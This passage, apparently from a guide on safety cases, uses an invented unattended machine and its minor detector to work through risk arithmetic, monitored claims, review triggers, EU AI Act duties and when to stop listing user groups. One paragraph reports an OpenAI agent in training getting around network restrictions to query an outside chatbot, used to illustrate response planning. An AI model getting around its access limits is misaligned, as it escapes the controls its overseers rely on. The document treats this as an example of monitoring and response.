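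| 20% | 90% | 5% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2.00 |

Compared with the first row, the strict detector in the third row stops 400 more minors and 14,250 more adults, or about 36 extra adults for each extra minor. That may be acceptable if a stop means a short call with a support agent, but it would be hard to defend if each of those adults lost a trip to work.

With 1% minors, the average risk is only 1.39 even without a detector, though the risk to each lone minor is unchanged. With 20% minors, the detector lowers the average from 8.8 to 2, which only matches the risk with the old operator.

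The 90% figure applies to one attempt, and a refused child can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, a child who tried five times would have a 41% chance of getting in. But the attempts are not independent, since a tall 16-year-old may pass every time and a small eight-year-old may never pass. A company should measure how many determined minors eventually get in, as well as how many attempts it blocks.

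We can use the same example to roughly compare the detector with restoring a human attendant. If each stop takes $2 of an agent's time, the detector in the first row costs $18,500 a month for 9,250 stops and prevents about 0.18 injuries, or roughly $100,000 per injury prevented. Attendants who cost $1.50 per use and turn away every lone minor would cost $150,000 a month and prevent 0.2 injuries, or $750,000 per injury prevented. The detector is cheaper by this measure, which leaves out the cost of building it, the loss of privacy and whatever else an attendant does, such as helping after a breakdown.

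### Turning the assumption into a monitored claim

The share of minors and the detector's accuracy will both change over time, so the safety case should treat them as claims that somebody checks. In safety engineering, a defeater is a fact or doubt that would break a step in the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it.

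A safety case might claim that lone minors make up less than 1% of completed uses. A reliable count of 3% would be a rebutting defeater. Evidence that staff had reviewed only the uses the detector flagged would be an undercutting defeater. The claim might still be true, but the original count would be no evidence for it, because it left out the minors the detector had missed.

For the invented machine, the full entry in the safety case might be:

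| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Lone minors account for less than 1% of completed uses |
| Defeater | Minors are using adults' accounts and getting past the detector |
| Indicator | The number of lone minors in a random monthly sample of 5,000 completed uses, which staff review without seeing the detector's result |
| Limit | 38 |
| Response | Within a week, attendants return to the sites with the most minors, or unattended use stops there |
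| Person responsible | A named manager whose pay does not depend on the number of uses |

If the true share were 1%, the sample would contain 50 lone minors on average, and it would contain 38 or fewer less than 5% of the time. A count within the limit is fairly strong evidence that the true share is below 1%. With the first detector, about 0.55% of completed uses are by lone minors, so a normal month's sample would contain 27 or 28, well below the limit. The 1% threshold is far enough below the break-even share of 2.6% to leave time to respond. The reviewers will sometimes misjudge a teenager's age, so the company should test them on people whose ages it knows.

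There is a cheaper indicator. The company can estimate the share of minors among everyone who tries to use the machine from the proportion that the detector flags:

share of minors = (share flagged − share of adults wrongly stopped) ÷ (share of minors caught − share of adults wrongly stopped)

In the example, the detector flags 9.25% of all attempts, so the estimate is (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 5%, which is correct. But suppose teenagers learn how to fool the detector and it now catches only 60% of minors. It then flags 7.75%, and a company that still assumes 90% would estimate the share at 3.2%, so it would look as if fewer minors were coming. This indicator is safe to use only if the company regularly tests the detector.

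The response also needs planning, because a warning is of little use if nobody acts on it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around the company's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI's central control system can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A company that runs elevators or taxis can usually take longer, but somebody still needs the authority to act without everyone's agreement.

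### What should reopen the analysis

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, links safety reviews to changes in how people use a model. A new model begins in an isolated research environment. Employees then use it for ordinary work before the company releases it to the public. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a review before each move.

When OpenAI's staff start using a model at work, it can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Releasing the model brings in a much wider range of people and tasks, including users who want to cause harm. Before releasing its most capable models, OpenAI adds outside testing and re-examines alerts from when staff were using them.

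This is a good model for other deployers because the reviews happen before the new people arrive. But release is the last of the three stages, and users keep changing after it. OpenAI still investigates users after release, looking for cyberattacks, biological weapons work, attempts to copy its models, and misbehaviour by the models, but this might not reveal that beginners had replaced professionals. A company that copied the scheme could add further stages, such as the first sale to schools or the first version that works without an expert nearby.

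Besides the fixed review date, other events should reopen the analysis:

- The indicator passes its limit, or somebody finds a new defeater.
- The deployer removes a person or a check, even one with no official safety function, such as a receptionist.
- Someone outside the listed groups gets hurt or has a near miss, including at a similar service elsewhere.

In some cases the law will require this work. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage and review risks throughout a system's life. They must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The Act ties this duty to the system's "intended purpose", but the same article also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a provider would have a weak argument that a product meant for adults raises no question about children.

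The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI that forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Even then, the duty will not cover many of the products where occupants have changed, since most general-purpose chatbots do not count as high-risk.

### When to stop listing people

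A common objection is that the list of possible users never ends. Besides children and drunk people, it could include sleepwalkers, people carrying ladders and people who speak none of the languages on the sign. A small company cannot analyse all of them, and a long list might distract it from the few groups that matter.

Many different people lead to the same hazard. A six-year-old, a person with dementia and a tourist may all be unable to use the help button, and one better button could serve all three. Guiochet found similar repetition in the robot studies, where different guide words kept producing the same hazards. The analysis of the walking robot's tasks and messages covered 993 deviations but yielded 16 distinct hazards. A deployer can therefore stop when considering more kinds of people reveals no new hazards, without having to list every kind.

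A workable stopping rule has two parts:

1. Stop adding groups after two sessions in a row, with different participants, produce no hazard that the existing controls fail to cover.
2. Set a group aside if it would add very little to the average risk even on pessimistic estimates, and none of its members would face a risk above the limit for an individual.

For the second part, the deployer multiplies the group's highest plausible share by its highest plausible risk. A group with at most 0.1% of uses and a risk of at most 50 injuries per million adds no more than 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 per million to the average. The company might accept that when the total is 1.2 per million, as long as 50 per million is below its limit for any individual. The safety case should still record the group and the estimate, because the share may grow.

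The rule is limited by the participants' imagination. Two sessions of engineers may agree because they have the same blind spot, and nobody can estimate what share of occupants belongs to a group that nobody has thought of. Asking an outsider to argue that the case is wrong should help, but Guiochet acknowledges that no single technique finds every hazard.

The deployer can at least find out afterwards whether it stopped listing groups too early. Whoever investigates accidents and near misses should note whether the person involved belonged to a listed group. If three of the first ten did not, the team needs to revisit the list.
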